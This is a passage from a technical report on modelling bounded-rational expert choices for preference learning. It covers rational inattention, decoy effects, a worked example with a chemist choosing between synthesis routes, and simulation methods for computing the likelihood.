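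Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) applied this definition to psychology in *Computational Rationality*. A theory in their framework specifies a utility function, an environment to which the person has adapted, and a bounded machine (a mind with particular limits). It predicts the behaviour that gives the highest utility on that machine in that environment. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) also used the name "computational rationality", for an approach they saw emerging in neuroscience, psychology and artificial intelligence. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) called their closely related method *resource-rational analysis*, which treats human cognition as the best use of limited computational resources.

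This assumption does not require experts to solve an optimisation problem consciously. In a summary of his own research, Lieder (2020) describes evidence that people in a new environment gradually learn to use their time and mental resources more rationally. The assumption is therefore safer for a chemist who has compared routes for years than for one seeing this kind of query for the first time.

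Computational rationality gives a different account of the attraction effect. Suppose someone can rank three gambles by chance of winning and by size of prize, but cannot multiply the two accurately. The target has the best chance, followed by the decoy and then the competitor. The competitor has the largest prize, followed by the target and then the decoy. The target is better than the decoy on both, so it must be worth more, which leaves three possible rankings by expected value. The target beats the competitor in two of them, so Farmer and colleagues put the probability that the target is better at two-thirds.

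That figure treats the three rankings as equally likely. If chances and prizes are independent and spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the probability is five-sixths. Without the decoy it would be one half, since each gamble leads on one attribute. The decoy is therefore useful evidence for a person who can't calculate exactly, and favouring the target is sensible. When the gap in expected value is large, even a rough calculation reveals it, and the evidence from the decoy matters less. Howes and colleagues developed this reasoning into a full choice model, which combines a noisy calculation with impressions of which option is higher on each attribute.

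### From the principle to a likelihood

A response model follows from the principle in three steps.

1. Specify the latent utility with its weights w, the environment, which is the range of options the person expects to meet, and the *cognitive bounds*, the limits on perception, memory and calculation within which the person chooses. The choice parameters θ describe these bounds. They determine how likely the person is to form each internal impression o of a query x.
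2. Find the best *policy* within the bounds. A policy is a rule that turns impressions into answers, and the best one, π*, gives the highest expected utility, minus the cost of any effort.
3. Work out how often that policy produces each answer:

p(y | x, w, θ) = Σ π*(y | o) p(o | x, w, θ), with the sum over all impressions o.

The third step is the response model. The person's answers vary because their impressions vary, even if the policy always gives the same answer to the same impression.

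In a simple case, the person's impression is an estimate of each option's utility with an independent normal error of size σ. If the two options come from the same environment, the best policy is to choose the option with the higher estimate, which gives the answer probabilities of Thurstone's Case V. Thurstone assumed that people choose the stronger impression, whereas here that rule follows from finding the best policy for a person with this kind of noise.

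The recipe separates what the person wants from what limits them, because w defines success and θ defines which policies are possible. It also rules out some of the explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann found could not be excluded by observation. One such explanation is that a chemist who always picks the cheaper route wants high costs. If she can reliably find the cheaper route, she can also find the more expensive one, so no amount of noise in her calculations would make always picking the cheaper route the best available policy for achieving high costs. For the same reason, the model no longer needs a separate assumption that β is positive.

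Because the model separates w from θ, it also predicts how the chemist's answers would change with her circumstances. More time or a clearer display would ease her limits without changing her preferences, so her answers should move closer to those implied by w alone.

### Bradley–Terry as the best response to costly information

The Bradley–Terry model also follows from the recipe if the limit is the effort of acquiring information, measured in a particular way. This approach, which economists call *rational inattention*, assumes that people can learn as much as they like about their options before choosing, but that learning takes effort.

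Suppose the chemist can see two routes but has not yet worked out how well each would suit her. Let ω stand for the facts that would settle this, and μ(ω) for the probability she gives those facts before she studies the routes. Let u(a, ω) be the utility of route a, which is either A or B, if the facts are ω. Her strategy is the set of probabilities π(a | ω) that she chooses route a when the facts are ω. These probabilities depend strongly on the facts if she studies the routes carefully, and not at all if she guesses.

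Claude Shannon's theory of communication supplies a measure of how much information a strategy uses, called *mutual information*:

I = Σ μ(ω) π(a | ω) log [π(a | ω) / π̄(a)], with the sum over all facts ω and both routes a.

Here π̄(a) is the overall probability of choosing a, averaged over the possible facts. I is zero when she guesses and increases as her choices follow the facts more closely. If each unit of information costs her κ, the best strategy maximises

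Σ μ(ω) π(a | ω) u(a, ω) − κI.

To find it, consider a small increase in π(a | ω). Her expected utility rises at the rate μ(ω)u(a, ω), and her information cost rises at the rate κμ(ω) log [π(a | ω)/π̄(a)]. For any given facts, her two probabilities must add up to 1, so she can choose A more often only by choosing B less often. At the best strategy, she can't gain by shifting a little probability from one to the other, so the net benefit must be the same for both. Dividing by μ(ω) gives

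u(A, ω) − κ log [π(A | ω)/π̄(A)] = u(B, ω) − κ log [π(B | ω)/π̄(B)],

and rearranging gives

log [π(A | ω)/π(B | ω)] = log [π̄(A)/π̄(B)] + (u(A, ω) − u(B, ω))/κ.

If the routes look equally promising before she studies them, π̄(A) and π̄(B) are both one half, so the first term on the right is zero and the equation reduces to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1/κ. Matějka and McKay (2015) proved the general version, which allows any number of options, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*.

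For the cost-minded chemist, one route has a utility of 1.0 and the other 0.5, and at first she has no idea which is which. If κ = 0.2, then β = 5 and she picks the better route 92% of the time. Her average utility is 0.96, or 0.88 after the cost of information. If she studied the routes until she was certain, she would always get 1.0 but would have only 0.86 left after that cost. Guessing would have no information cost but would give her only 0.75 on average, so her best strategy is to gather some information and accept an 8% chance of choosing the worse route.

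Her answers also depend on her expectations. Suppose she knows from experience that the route listed as A is better 80% of the time. With κ = 0.2, she now picks A 99% of the time when it is better, and still picks it 32% of the time when B is better. If κ = 1, the best strategy is to pick A every time without studying either route. An observer who assumes ordinary Bradley–Terry would then conclude that she strongly values whatever A offers, even though her answers contain no information about the routes in the query.

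In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), Xing points out two limits of the derivation. First, it describes choices under one set of facts, so it does not directly give the probability of an answer averaged over all possible sets of facts. Second, it applies only when the person is uncertain and uses both options. A chemist who already knew that A was better would always choose it, however small the difference. The noise in this model comes from the effort of working out which option is better, and the model doesn't cover slips of the hand or changes of mood.

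A different bound can produce a different likelihood. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) replaced Shannon's measure with more general measures of how much effort information takes to process. They showed that, for a given set of prior beliefs, the best strategy can then match any random utility model. Bradley–Terry is therefore one of many possible likelihoods, and a modeller who chooses it in effect assumes something about what people find difficult.

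### When some comparisons are harder to judge

The derivation gives every query the same cost κ, but some differences are easier to notice than others. A chemist can see at once that one route costs twice as much as another. She may need an hour to notice that one of them has an unstable intermediate. Xing therefore lets the cost vary from query to query. With Δ for the difference in utility that the person would find after full reflection, the log-odds of the answer to query z are

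η_z + β_z Δ_z.

The multiplier β_z is high when the difference is easy to see, and η_z is a default tendency to choose one option, for example because it comes first. Xing presents this formula as motivated by rational inattention, not strictly derived from it.

Under Bradley–Terry, a 50–50 split always means that the options are almost equally good. In this model, it can also mean that they differ greatly but people rarely notice the difference.

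This can change the ranking an observer learns. Suppose routes A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and a chemist chooses A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. She favours the better route in every pair, but A's advantage over C is harder to see than B's. If an observer fits a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, the model ranks B above A because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A, and more answers of the same kind won't correct the error.

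Including attention in the model does not automatically solve the problem. Xing proves that if β and η can take any value for each pair, every set of utilities can fit the same answers perfectly. If there are no default tendencies, the answers still show which option is better in each pair, but not by how much. The model needs restrictions from elsewhere, such as a single β for all queries that show the same attributes in the same format.

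Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If Bradley–Terry is right, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A) must add up to zero. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, the part of the log-odds that broke this rule was 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where Bradley–Terry was true. If Bradley–Terry were true, a result this large would occur less than 1% of the time. But the best Bradley–Terry fit lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, so the violation hardly matters for predicting votes. Uneven attention is only one possible cause, since the votes came from many people with different prompts.

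A second dataset supports the idea more directly. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so Xing knew the true difference each time. The steepness of the response curve varied by a factor of six between people. A single answer gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but almost none about how much closer. Response time gave 0.035 bits per judgment about how much closer, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A system that logs how long a chemist takes to answer could use that time to help separate small differences from hidden ones. However, judging angles is much simpler than judging routes, and a chemist may also answer slowly when a difference is important but hard to judge.

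### When the limit is memory

A change in a person's limits can change their strategy as well as cause more errors. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) shows this with simulated people who forget. Each one walks through a T-shaped maze with an object in a room at the bottom, and earns a reward by remembering the object and walking to the arm with the same object. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability θ.

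Zhu and colleagues computed the best policy for each value of θ. With perfect memory, the simulated person glances at the object and goes straight to the matching arm. At θ = 0.4, the person looks for longer, and at θ = 0.7, the person sometimes goes back to check. At θ = 1, looking is pointless, so the person walks to an arm at random. A model that added random errors to the perfect-memory policy would not reproduce these differences. Researchers using it could also mistake someone who skips the room because of a poor memory for someone who doesn't care about the reward.

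Zhu and colleagues then used these policies as a likelihood, adding some randomness to the actions. Their program updated a probability distribution over θ after each step a simulated person took. For a person with θ = 0.4, the program at first could not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, since both produce similar behaviour. After 100 steps, the average error across all values of θ was 0.0087. An assistant that used these estimates learned to leave people with good memories alone, to remind moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and to tell the most forgetful where to go.

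These results show that an observer can recover a limit from behaviour when it knows the goal, the environment and the kind of limit. The experiment used the same model to generate the behaviour and to interpret it, and no human took part. The program was given the simulated people's goals, so the experiment doesn't show that an observer could learn w and θ together.

### Can the principle be wrong?

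A theorist who is free to choose the bounds can make any behaviour optimal. Suppose the bounds allow only the policy the chemist follows. That policy is then optimal whatever she wants, so her answers provide no evidence about w. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores the reward function, redescribed as a cognitive limit. The result of Fosgerau and colleagues is a less artificial example, since a modeller who can adjust the cost of information can reproduce a very wide range of choice probabilities.

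Defenders of the principle accept part of this. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) write that the assumption of optimality is "maintained (but not tested)". When a prediction fails, they revise the theory of the bounds and test it again. They reply that the bounds should come from evidence about the mind. They cite Holmes and Cohen, who started from what is known about groups of neurons, derived the best possible performance in a task with two alternatives, and compared it with the data.

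The reply works well when the bounds are fixed before the test. A model with a Shannon cost, equal prior expectations and one κ for all queries makes a definite prediction about loops of comparisons, and the Chatbot Arena votes contradict it. Howes and colleagues' model of Wedell's experiment did better. They set its noise using only how often people switched against the decoy's influence. The model then correctly predicted the attraction effect for three types of decoy and its absence for the fourth, although it overestimated the size of the effect.

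Other apparent successes are weaker evidence. The attraction effect shrinks as the gap in expected value grows, but many models would predict this, because any influence on a choice matters less when one option is clearly better. Explaining all three context effects doesn't single out one theory either. Dumbalska and colleagues can reproduce their map without assuming that people choose optimally, and *A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice* (Rigoli, Mathys and colleagues, 2017) derives the effects from the idea that people value each attribute relative to what they expected.

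Experiments have found that time pressure weakens the attraction effect. In the model of Howes and colleagues, more noise in the calculation strengthens the effect, while more errors about which option is higher on an attribute weaken it. If the modeller could decide after seeing the results which kind of error time pressure causes, the model could fit either a stronger or a weaker effect. Measuring both kinds of error separately, under the same time pressure, would remove that choice.

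The reply is less successful when the aim is to learn preferences, because two models may explain the same behaviour with different values of w and θ and predict new answers equally well. Measuring θ on questions with a known right answer can help. An observer could ask the chemist to pick the cheaper of two routes from their lists of reactants, estimate her calculation noise from her mistakes, and use that estimate to interpret her answers about which route she prefers. This works only if her noise is similar in both tasks, which the observer would have to check.

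The designer can also change the limits deliberately. If the chemist answers some queries in ten seconds and others with no time limit, a good model should infer the same w from both sets of answers and attribute the difference between them to θ. If the inferred weights change, either they include some effects of her limits or she discovered what she wants by thinking longer.

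## Writing the model for two options, with a worked example

A response model can't produce numbers until someone specifies its bounds. Howes and colleagues assumed that people calculate an option's value imprecisely and sometimes misjudge which option is higher on an attribute. Their model covers gambles, which have two attributes, a probability and a payoff. De Peuter and colleagues extended it to any number of attributes and to utilities with unknown weights, which an observer needs to infer a chemist's preferences from her answers.

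### Two impressions of the same routes

In this model, the chemist doesn't perceive the two routes exactly. She forms two kinds of impression and decides from those.

The first is a rough estimate of each route's utility:

ũ₁ = u(x₁) + e₁ and ũ₂ = u(x₂) + e₂.

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two routes, and the errors e₁ and e₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σcalc, the *calculation noise*. Howes and colleagues include in this noise every error a person makes when reading the attributes, as well as when combining them.

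The size of σcalc can be interpreted only relative to the size of the utilities. Doubling every weight and σcalc together leaves all the answer probabilities unchanged. The modeller therefore has to fix one of the two scales, and De Peuter and colleagues do so by requiring the weight vector to have length 1.

The second kind of impression is the *ordinal observation*. For each attribute k, the chemist gets a sense of how Route 1 compares with Route 2. The true relation is

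- "higher" if x₁ₖ > x₂ₖ + τₖ
- "lower" if x₁ₖ < x₂ₖ − τₖ
- "equal" otherwise.

The tolerance τₖ is the largest difference she treats as a tie. For gambles, Howes and colleagues set it to 1.1 for dollar payoffs, so $12 and $13 count as equal, and to 0.011 for probabilities.

With probability ε, her impression is a random pick from the three relations, which is right a third of the time; otherwise, it matches the true relation. At ε = 0.3, she therefore misjudges an attribute 20% of the time. Comparing two routes on two attributes gives two ordinal observations, with nine possible combinations.

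### How the chemist combines them

The chemist knows her own weights, in the sense that her estimates centre on the right values, even if she can't state them. She also knows how unreliable her impressions are and what routes usually look like. The best use of all this is Bayes' rule. Writing õ for the set of ordinal observations, her belief about the two utilities is

p(u₁, u₂ | ũ, õ, w, θ) ∝ p(ũ₁ | u₁) p(ũ₂ | u₂) × ∫ p(õ | x, θ) p(u₁ | x₁, w) p(u₂ | x₂, w) p(x₁) p(x₂) dx.

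The first two factors measure how well a pair of candidate utilities fits her rough estimates. The integral runs over every pair of routes that she might be looking at. A pair counts if it has those utilities, and it counts for more if such routes are common and would probably have given her these ordinal observations. She then works out the average utility of each route under this belief and picks the higher:

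y = the option with the largest E[uᵢ | ũ, õ, w, θ].

In the model, she has to guess which routes she is looking at, even though the software prints their attributes on the screen. The model assumes that the sizes of the differences affect her decision only through the rough estimates. From the ordinal observations, she learns that Route 1 is cheaper, but not by how much. This assumption is questionable for an expert reading two prices, because she can see at a glance that one gap is large and another small, and the model has no separate way to represent that impression.

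### What the observer has to average over

The observer sees the routes and the answer, but neither set of impressions. It therefore has to average over both:

p(y | x, w, θ) = Σ p(õ | x, θ) ∫ p(y | ũ, õ, w, θ) p(ũ | x, w, θ) dũ, with the sum over all possible õ.

The term p(y | ũ, õ, w, θ) is always 0 or 1, because the chemist's impressions settle her answer.

In Thurstone's model, the weights affect the answer only through the difference between the two utilities. In this model, they also determine how the chemist interprets the ordinal observations. The observation that Route 1 is cheaper but less reliable favours Route 1 if she cares mostly about cost, and Route 2 if she cares mostly about reliability. For most sets of options, neither the chemist's integral nor the observer's has a simple formula, and approximating them takes simulation.

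### Which context effects the model reproduced

Howes and colleagues ran the model on the gambles from Wedell's experiment, with an environment fitted to those gambles. When calculation noise was zero, decoys had no effect, since a person who knows the exact values gains nothing from ordinal observations. With any noise above zero, the simulated person favoured whichever gamble beat the decoy.

With σcalc = 0.35, ε = 0.1 and an exponent of 1.5 on the probabilities, the model's fitted choice rates differed from those of Wedell's participants by 1.2 percentage points on average. The original work fixed ε at 0 in several of the simulations but not in this fit, although De Peuter and colleagues describe it as fixed at 0 there.

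The table shows how each kind of third option changed choices in the simulations.

| Third option | Effect on the nearby option in the model | Effect in people |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the nearby option but not the other (attraction) | Chosen more | Chosen more |
| Worse than both main options on payoff (control) | No effect | No effect |
| More extreme than the nearby option (compromise) | Chosen more | Chosen more |
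| Almost a copy of the nearby option (similarity) | Chosen less | Chosen less |
| Better than the nearby option but unavailable (phantom) | Chosen less | Mixed |

In the model, the similarity effect comes from substitution. Two nearly identical options share the choices that one of them would have received alone. The size of the compromise effect varies with the range of payoffs the simulated person expects from the environment.

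The model is weakest on phantom decoys, which are options that people see but can't have, such as a gamble that the experimenter withdraws before the choice. In the model, seeing something better than a gamble is evidence against that gamble. Howes and colleagues cite one lottery experiment in which people behaved this way, but they also report two experiments on consumer products in which phantoms mostly made the nearby option more popular. In one of these, 79 of 262 participants consistently moved towards the nearby option and only 27 moved away from it. In a further study, the direction depended on whether people knew beforehand that the phantom was unavailable. The model can't easily explain that result, because it doesn't represent the order in which people learn things.

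Howes and colleagues also had to show that using ordinal observations increases earnings, since otherwise a rational person would ignore them. They simulated 10 million choices among three gambles at each noise level. With no calculation noise, the simulated person earned the maximum, 75.69 points on average. As noise increased, earnings fell, but they fell more slowly for a person who also used ordinal observations than for one who relied on rough estimates alone. A person who relies on estimates alone is never swayed by a decoy, but earns less in the long run.

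### Ethical choices and disagreement about order

An ordinal observation assumes that there is a fact about which option is higher. This holds for price, but it may not hold for an attribute such as the motive for a crime. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, tested attraction decoys on choices of this kind.

Hao and Lewis began with numerical options. In a repeat of Wedell's experiment, 150 students chose between gambles such as a 40% chance of $25 and a 30% chance of $33. Another 51 students saw the same numbers as rescue plans after a hurricane, for example a 40% chance of saving 25 people. Each student saw every pair of main options twice, with the decoy placed next to a different one each time. Most chose the same option both times. For those who switched, Hao and Lewis calculated the share of switches that followed the decoy. Without an attraction effect, this share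 would be one half.

The estimated share was 66% for gambles and 82% for rescue plans when the decoy was worse than the target on one attribute. With control decoys, which were worse than both main options, the shares were 47% for gambles and 38% for rescue plans, neither clearly different from 50%.

Two online experiments, with 475 and 456 people in the analyses, then used attributes without numbers. Participants chose which prisoner to release from a crowded jail, given each one's motive and the age of the victim, or which laptop to buy, given its price and how the maker treated its workers. The results varied by scenario. In the first experiment, only 43% of the switches between laptops followed the decoy. After Hao and Lewis widened the price differences, 93% did, though few people switched at all.

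Some of this variation came from disagreement about how to rank the prisoners' motives. Suppose one prisoner robbed a child to buy medicine for his own sick child, and another robbed a child to buy medicine for a sick parent. The designers expected people to judge the first more leniently, which made the second prisoner the decoy. For anyone who judges the second more leniently, the target and the decoy are reversed. Hao and Lewis simulated 500 people whose rankings came from a pilot study of 57 participants, and these rankings alone predicted part of the difference between scenarios.

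The same problem could arise with chemists, who may disagree about whether a toxic solvent is worse than an unstable intermediate. If the software uses a single ranking for two chemists who disagree, it will treat one chemist's sensible choices as errors. For attributes without numbers, the designer should therefore ask each expert for a ranking first.

Hao and Lewis prefer the explanation of Howes and colleagues, although they did not fit that model to their data. They point out that students who followed the decoy more often also chose gambles with a higher expected value, as one would expect if following it is rational. This is weaker support than it seems, because the correlation could appear even if ordinal observations played no role. The two main gambles were worth about $10 each, so a student could lose value only by picking decoys, and a student who picks decoys has fewer chances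 to switch between targets. The correlation did not appear for the rescue plans, where nearly everyone was close to the maximum.

### Two limits for pairs

When Howes and colleagues removed the decoy from their simulations, the two remaining gambles, which had equal expected value, were each chosen about half the time at every level of noise. Ordinal observations can still matter in pairs, though. In another environment, they found that knowing only which gamble had the higher probability and which had the higher payoff made the one with the higher payoff worth slightly more on average. That advantage can be much larger when one attribute carries more weight than the other. Two limiting cases show how large the effect of ordinal observations on a pair can be.

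The first limit removes them, which leaves the chemist with only her rough estimates. Picking the higher estimate gives Thurstone's Case V, but the full model has her pick the higher inferred utility. The two rules agree if she expects the same distribution of utilities for each route, independently of the other. Her belief about Route 1 then depends only on ũ₁, and her belief about Route 2 only on ũ₂. With normal errors, the average utility that she infers from an estimate ũ rises with ũ at the rate

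Var(u | ũ) / σcalc²,

where Var(u | ũ) is the variance of her belief about the utility after forming the estimate. This rate is positive whenever she is uncertain. Both routes share the same rising curve, so the route with the higher estimate also has the higher inferred utility, and she picks it. Her answers therefore follow Thurstone's formula, with σcalc as the noise:

p(Route 1) = Φ( (u₁ − u₂) / (√2 σcalc) ).

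The full model reaches the same limit when ε = 1, which makes the ordinal observations random, and when τ is so large that the expert perceives every pair as tied.

For the second limit, suppose the ordinal observations are perfect (ε = 0 and τ = 0) and every weight is positive. If Route 1 is better on every attribute, the chemist knows it, so every pair of routes that fits her observations has u₁ > u₂. The average of u₁ is then greater than the average of u₂ whatever her rough estimates are, and she chooses Route 1 with probability 1, however small its lead.

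Thurstone's model gives a very different probability. With σcalc = 1 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it predicts that an expert will choose a route that leads by 0.01 on both attributes only 50.3% of the time. An expert who can see that one route is both cheaper and more reliable will surely choose it more often than that.

Because this version of the model treats choices as certain, it can't handle some mistakes. If the chemist picks the route that is worse on everything, perhaps because she clicked the wrong button, her answer has a probability of zero under every set of positive weights. Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, so it can't update the estimate of her weights. In the gambles that Hao and Lewis used, students chose a plainly inferior option at least once in more than 10% of the pairs of questions.

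### A worked example

Most useful queries involve a trade-off, so neither route in the example below is better in every respect. The example and the normal approximation that makes it solvable by hand are original to this report.

Suppose that routes vary in low cost and reliability, and that these attributes are independent and normally distributed across routes, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let σcalc = 1 and ε = τ = 0. Route 1 leads by 0.5 on low cost and trails by 1.833 on reliability. Under hypothesis A, the chemist is cost-minded, with a weight of 0.7 on low cost and 0.3 on reliability. Under hypothesis B, she is reliability-minded, and the weights are reversed.

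1. **True difference in utility.** Write Δ for u₁ − u₂. Under A, it is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1.833 = −0.200. Under B, it is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 1.833 = −1.133. Route 2 is better in both cases, but only slightly better under A.

2. **What the orderings reveal.** The difference between two routes on one attribute has a variance of 2. If the chemist knows only that Route 1 leads on low cost, the lead she should expect is 2/√π = 1.128, with a variance of 2 − 4/π = 0.727. The same figures apply to reliability, with the sign of the lead reversed.

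3. **The difference she expects from the orderings.** Under A, the mean is m = 0.7 × 1.128 − 0.3 × 1.128 = 0.451, and the variance is v = (0.7² + 0.3²) × 0.727 = 0.42. Under B, the variance is the same and the mean is −0.451. The real distribution is lopsided, and the approximation replaces it with a normal distribution that has this mean and variance.

4. **Adding the rough estimates.** Let g be the gap ũ₁ − ũ₂ between her two estimates. Its error has a variance of 2. When both sources of evidence are normal, the best combination weights each by the inverse of its variance, so the difference she infers is (m/v + g/2) / (1/v + 1/2). She picks Route 1 if this is positive, which means if g > −2m/v. The cut-off is −2.142 under A and +2.142 under B.

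5. **The probability of her answer.** Since g is normal with mean Δ and variance 2, the probability of choosing Route 1 is Φ( (Δ + 2m/v) / √2 ). Under A, this is Φ(1.373) = 0.915. Under B, it is Φ(−2.316) = 0.010.

Thurstone's model omits the term 2m/v. It gives Φ(−0.141) = 0.444 under A and Φ(−0.801) = 0.212 under B.

Suppose the observer starts from even odds and the chemist picks Route 1. With the full model, the observer's belief in A rises to 0.915 / (0.915 + 0.010), or 99%. With Thurstone's model, it rises to 0.444 / (0.444 + 0.212), or 68%.

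In this example, the approximation understates how strongly the answer supports A. Integrating the true distribution numerically gives probabilities of about 0.96 and 0.003.

### Why she picks the worse route

A cost-minded chemist in this example chooses the slightly worse route nine times out of ten. Suppose she roughly estimates that Route 1 is worse by 1.1, but also knows that it is better on the attribute that matters more to her. Combining the two with the formula in step 4, she concludes that Route 1 is better by 0.18.

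This is still a sensible way to choose. When one route is cheaper and the other more reliable, the cheaper one is better for her 74% of the time. This query is among the other 26% because its gap in reliability is unusually wide. Across all pairs, including those where one route wins on both attributes, following the orderings alone would lead her to the better route 87% of the time, compared with 71% for following her rough estimates alone.

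The effect of noise is also unusual. For any σcalc, the approximate probability of choosing Route 1 is

Φ( Δ / (√2 σcalc) + √2 σcalc m/v ).

The first term is Thurstone's, and the second is the effect of the orderings. More noise shrinks the first term and increases the second. Under A, the chemist picks Route 1 about 10% of the time when σcalc = 0.1, because she can tell that Route 2 is better. At σcalc = 2, she picks Route 1 99.8% of the time. More noise makes her easier to predict here because she relies on a simple rule, whereas in Thurstone's model her answers would drift towards 50–50. A high σcalc is therefore not equivalent to a low β in Bradley–Terry, which makes answers more random.

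The next table repeats the calculation for other weights, with σcalc back at 1.

| Weight on low cost | Weight on reliability | Route 1 chosen, full model | Route 1 chosen, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.010 | 0.212 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.319 | 0.319 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.915 | 0.444 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.575 |

With equal weights, the lead on one attribute cancels the lead on the other, the orderings favour neither route, and the two models agree exactly. As the weights become unequal, the full model's choice probability moves quickly towards 0 or 1. Choosing Route 1 is therefore strong evidence about which attribute matters more to the chemist, but weak evidence about whether its weight is 0.7 or 0.9.

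### How far to trust a strong answer

If people do choose as the full model describes, an observer that ignores orderings loses most of the information in their answers. The chemist's choice of Route 1 multiplies the odds of A by about 89 in the full model and by 2.1 in Thurstone's. An observer using Thurstone's model would therefore need about six such answers to become as confident as one using the full model would be after a single answer. Experts have little time for queries, so needing fewer answers is a large benefit.

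But the full model can be badly wrong about someone who doesn't choose the way it assumes. Suppose the chemist is reliability-minded and follows her rough estimates, as in Thurstone's model. She picks Route 1 in 21% of queries, and if she does so on the first one, the observer becomes 99% sure that she is cost-minded. Each later choice of Route 2 multiplies the odds that she is reliability-minded by about 12, so it takes two of them to undo the mistake.

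Repeating the query would eventually settle the choice between A and B, but an observer that considers every possible value would still infer the wrong weights. A cost-minded chemist who follows her rough estimates picks Route 1 in 44% of her answers. In the full model, that rate corresponds to a weight on cost of about 0.53, but her true weight is 0.7. As she answered the same query more times, the observer would become more confident that she cares almost equally about both attributes.

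The observer can also make the opposite mistake, using Thurstone's model with σcalc = 1 when she follows the full model. She picks Route 1 92% of the time, but Thurstone's model predicts only 64% even with all the weight on cost, so the observer would conclude that reliability doesn't matter to her at all. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) raises a similar concern about Bradley–Terry, which may fail to recover people's true preference probabilities when its assumption about the structure of those probabilities is wrong.

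Raising ε above 0 makes the full model less extreme because the chemist sometimes gets an ordering wrong and, knowing this, gives all her orderings less weight. The table shows the result for the original query, calculated with the same normal approximation and summed over all nine combinations of ordinal observations.

| ε | Route 1 chosen under A | Route 1 chosen under B | Belief in A after she picks Route 1 |
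|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.915 | 0.010 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.212 | 68% |

The first step makes the most difference. At ε = 0.1, the value that Howes and colleagues fitted to Wedell's data, the answer multiplies the odds of A by 12, down from 89. With an error rate of 0.25, the average of the prior that De Peuter and colleagues used for human data, the factor falls to 5.

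A positive ε also gives every answer a nonzero probability. With ε = 0.1 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a chemist choosing between two almost identical routes, one barely better on both attributes, picks the better one about 95% of the time. The observer can then treat a stray click as a rare event and continue the inference.

An observer that sets ε to 0 for convenience therefore makes a strong assumption about the expert. We can test this assumption, as with calculation noise, by asking questions with a known right answer. In the model, the chemist errs with probability 2ε/3 when asked whether one route is higher than, lower than or equal to another on a single attribute, so 4 errors in 60 questions would suggest an ε of about 0.1.

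## Computing the likelihood by simulation and neural networks

The worked example was solvable by hand because it had two attributes, error-free ordinal observations and a normal approximation. In general, the chemist's average over the routes she might be seeing (the inner average) sits inside the observer's average over her impressions (the outer average). For two routes,

p(Route 1 | x, w, θ) = P( E[u₁ − u₂ | ũ, õ, w, θ] > 0 ),

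where E is the chemist's average and P is the observer's.

The inner average rarely has a formula because the ordinal observations restrict it to an awkward region, such as all pairs in which Route 1 is cheaper but less reliable, and because the environment may be a list of real options with no simple distribution. The observer also can't merge the two averages into one. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) shows that merging works when the outer quantity depends linearly on the inner one. The choice doesn't depend linearly on the difference the expert infers, because it jumps from Route 2 to Route 1 as soon as that difference passes zero.

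### Plain simulation

The direct method, nested Monte Carlo, estimates both averages from random draws. The observer draws M sets of impressions that the two routes might give the chemist. For each set, it draws N pairs of routes from the belief she would form, averages the utility of Route 1 minus that of Route 2, and counts a choice of Route 1 if the average is positive. The share of the M sets that lead to Route 1 estimates the probability that she chooses it.

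Rainforth and colleagues show that the result is generally biased unless both N and M grow. The table uses the same normal approximation as before to illustrate this for the cost-minded chemist who picks Route 1 with probability 0.915.

| Inner draws (N) | Estimated probability, with unlimited outer draws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.701 |
| 10 | 0.863 |
| 100 | 0.909 |
| Unlimited | 0.915 |

The error in each inner average acts like extra noise in her judgement, so the simulated chemist looks less decisive than the real one. The leading term of the bias is proportional to 1/N, a rate that *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) gives for probabilities of this form.

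Banks face the same calculation when they estimate the chance of a large loss on a portfolio. Giles and Haji-Ali (2018), in *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation*, explain that reducing the typical error to δ with plain nested simulation takes a number of outer draws proportional to 1/δ² and, for each of these, a number of inner draws proportional to 1/δ. Halving the error therefore takes eight times the work. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 requires 10,000 × 100 draws, or a million, for one probability. An observer comparing 1,000 candidate values of w and θ on 25 answers would need 25 billion draws.

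A rough inner average is often good enough, since an error changes the simulated choice only if it changes the sign of the difference. The observer can therefore save computation by making few inner draws when one route is clearly ahead, and many only when the two are nearly tied. Giles and Haji-Ali combine this with a method that corrects many fast, rough simulations with a few accurate ones. The amount of computation then grows only slightly faster than 1/δ², but the observer still has to repeat the calculation for every candidate w and θ.

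Fitting programs usually add up the logarithms of the answer probabilities, but the logarithm of a simulated share is a biased estimate, and it is minus infinity if no simulated answer matches the recorded one. The reliability-minded chemist picks Route 1 with probability 0.010, so 100 simulations would miss that answer 37% of the time. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) proposes simulating until an answer matches. If that takes K attempts, the estimated logarithm is −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1)), or zero when K = 1. The expected value of this estimate is exactly the true logarithm. The method corrects only the outer average, because each simulated answer still depends on the chemist's inner average.

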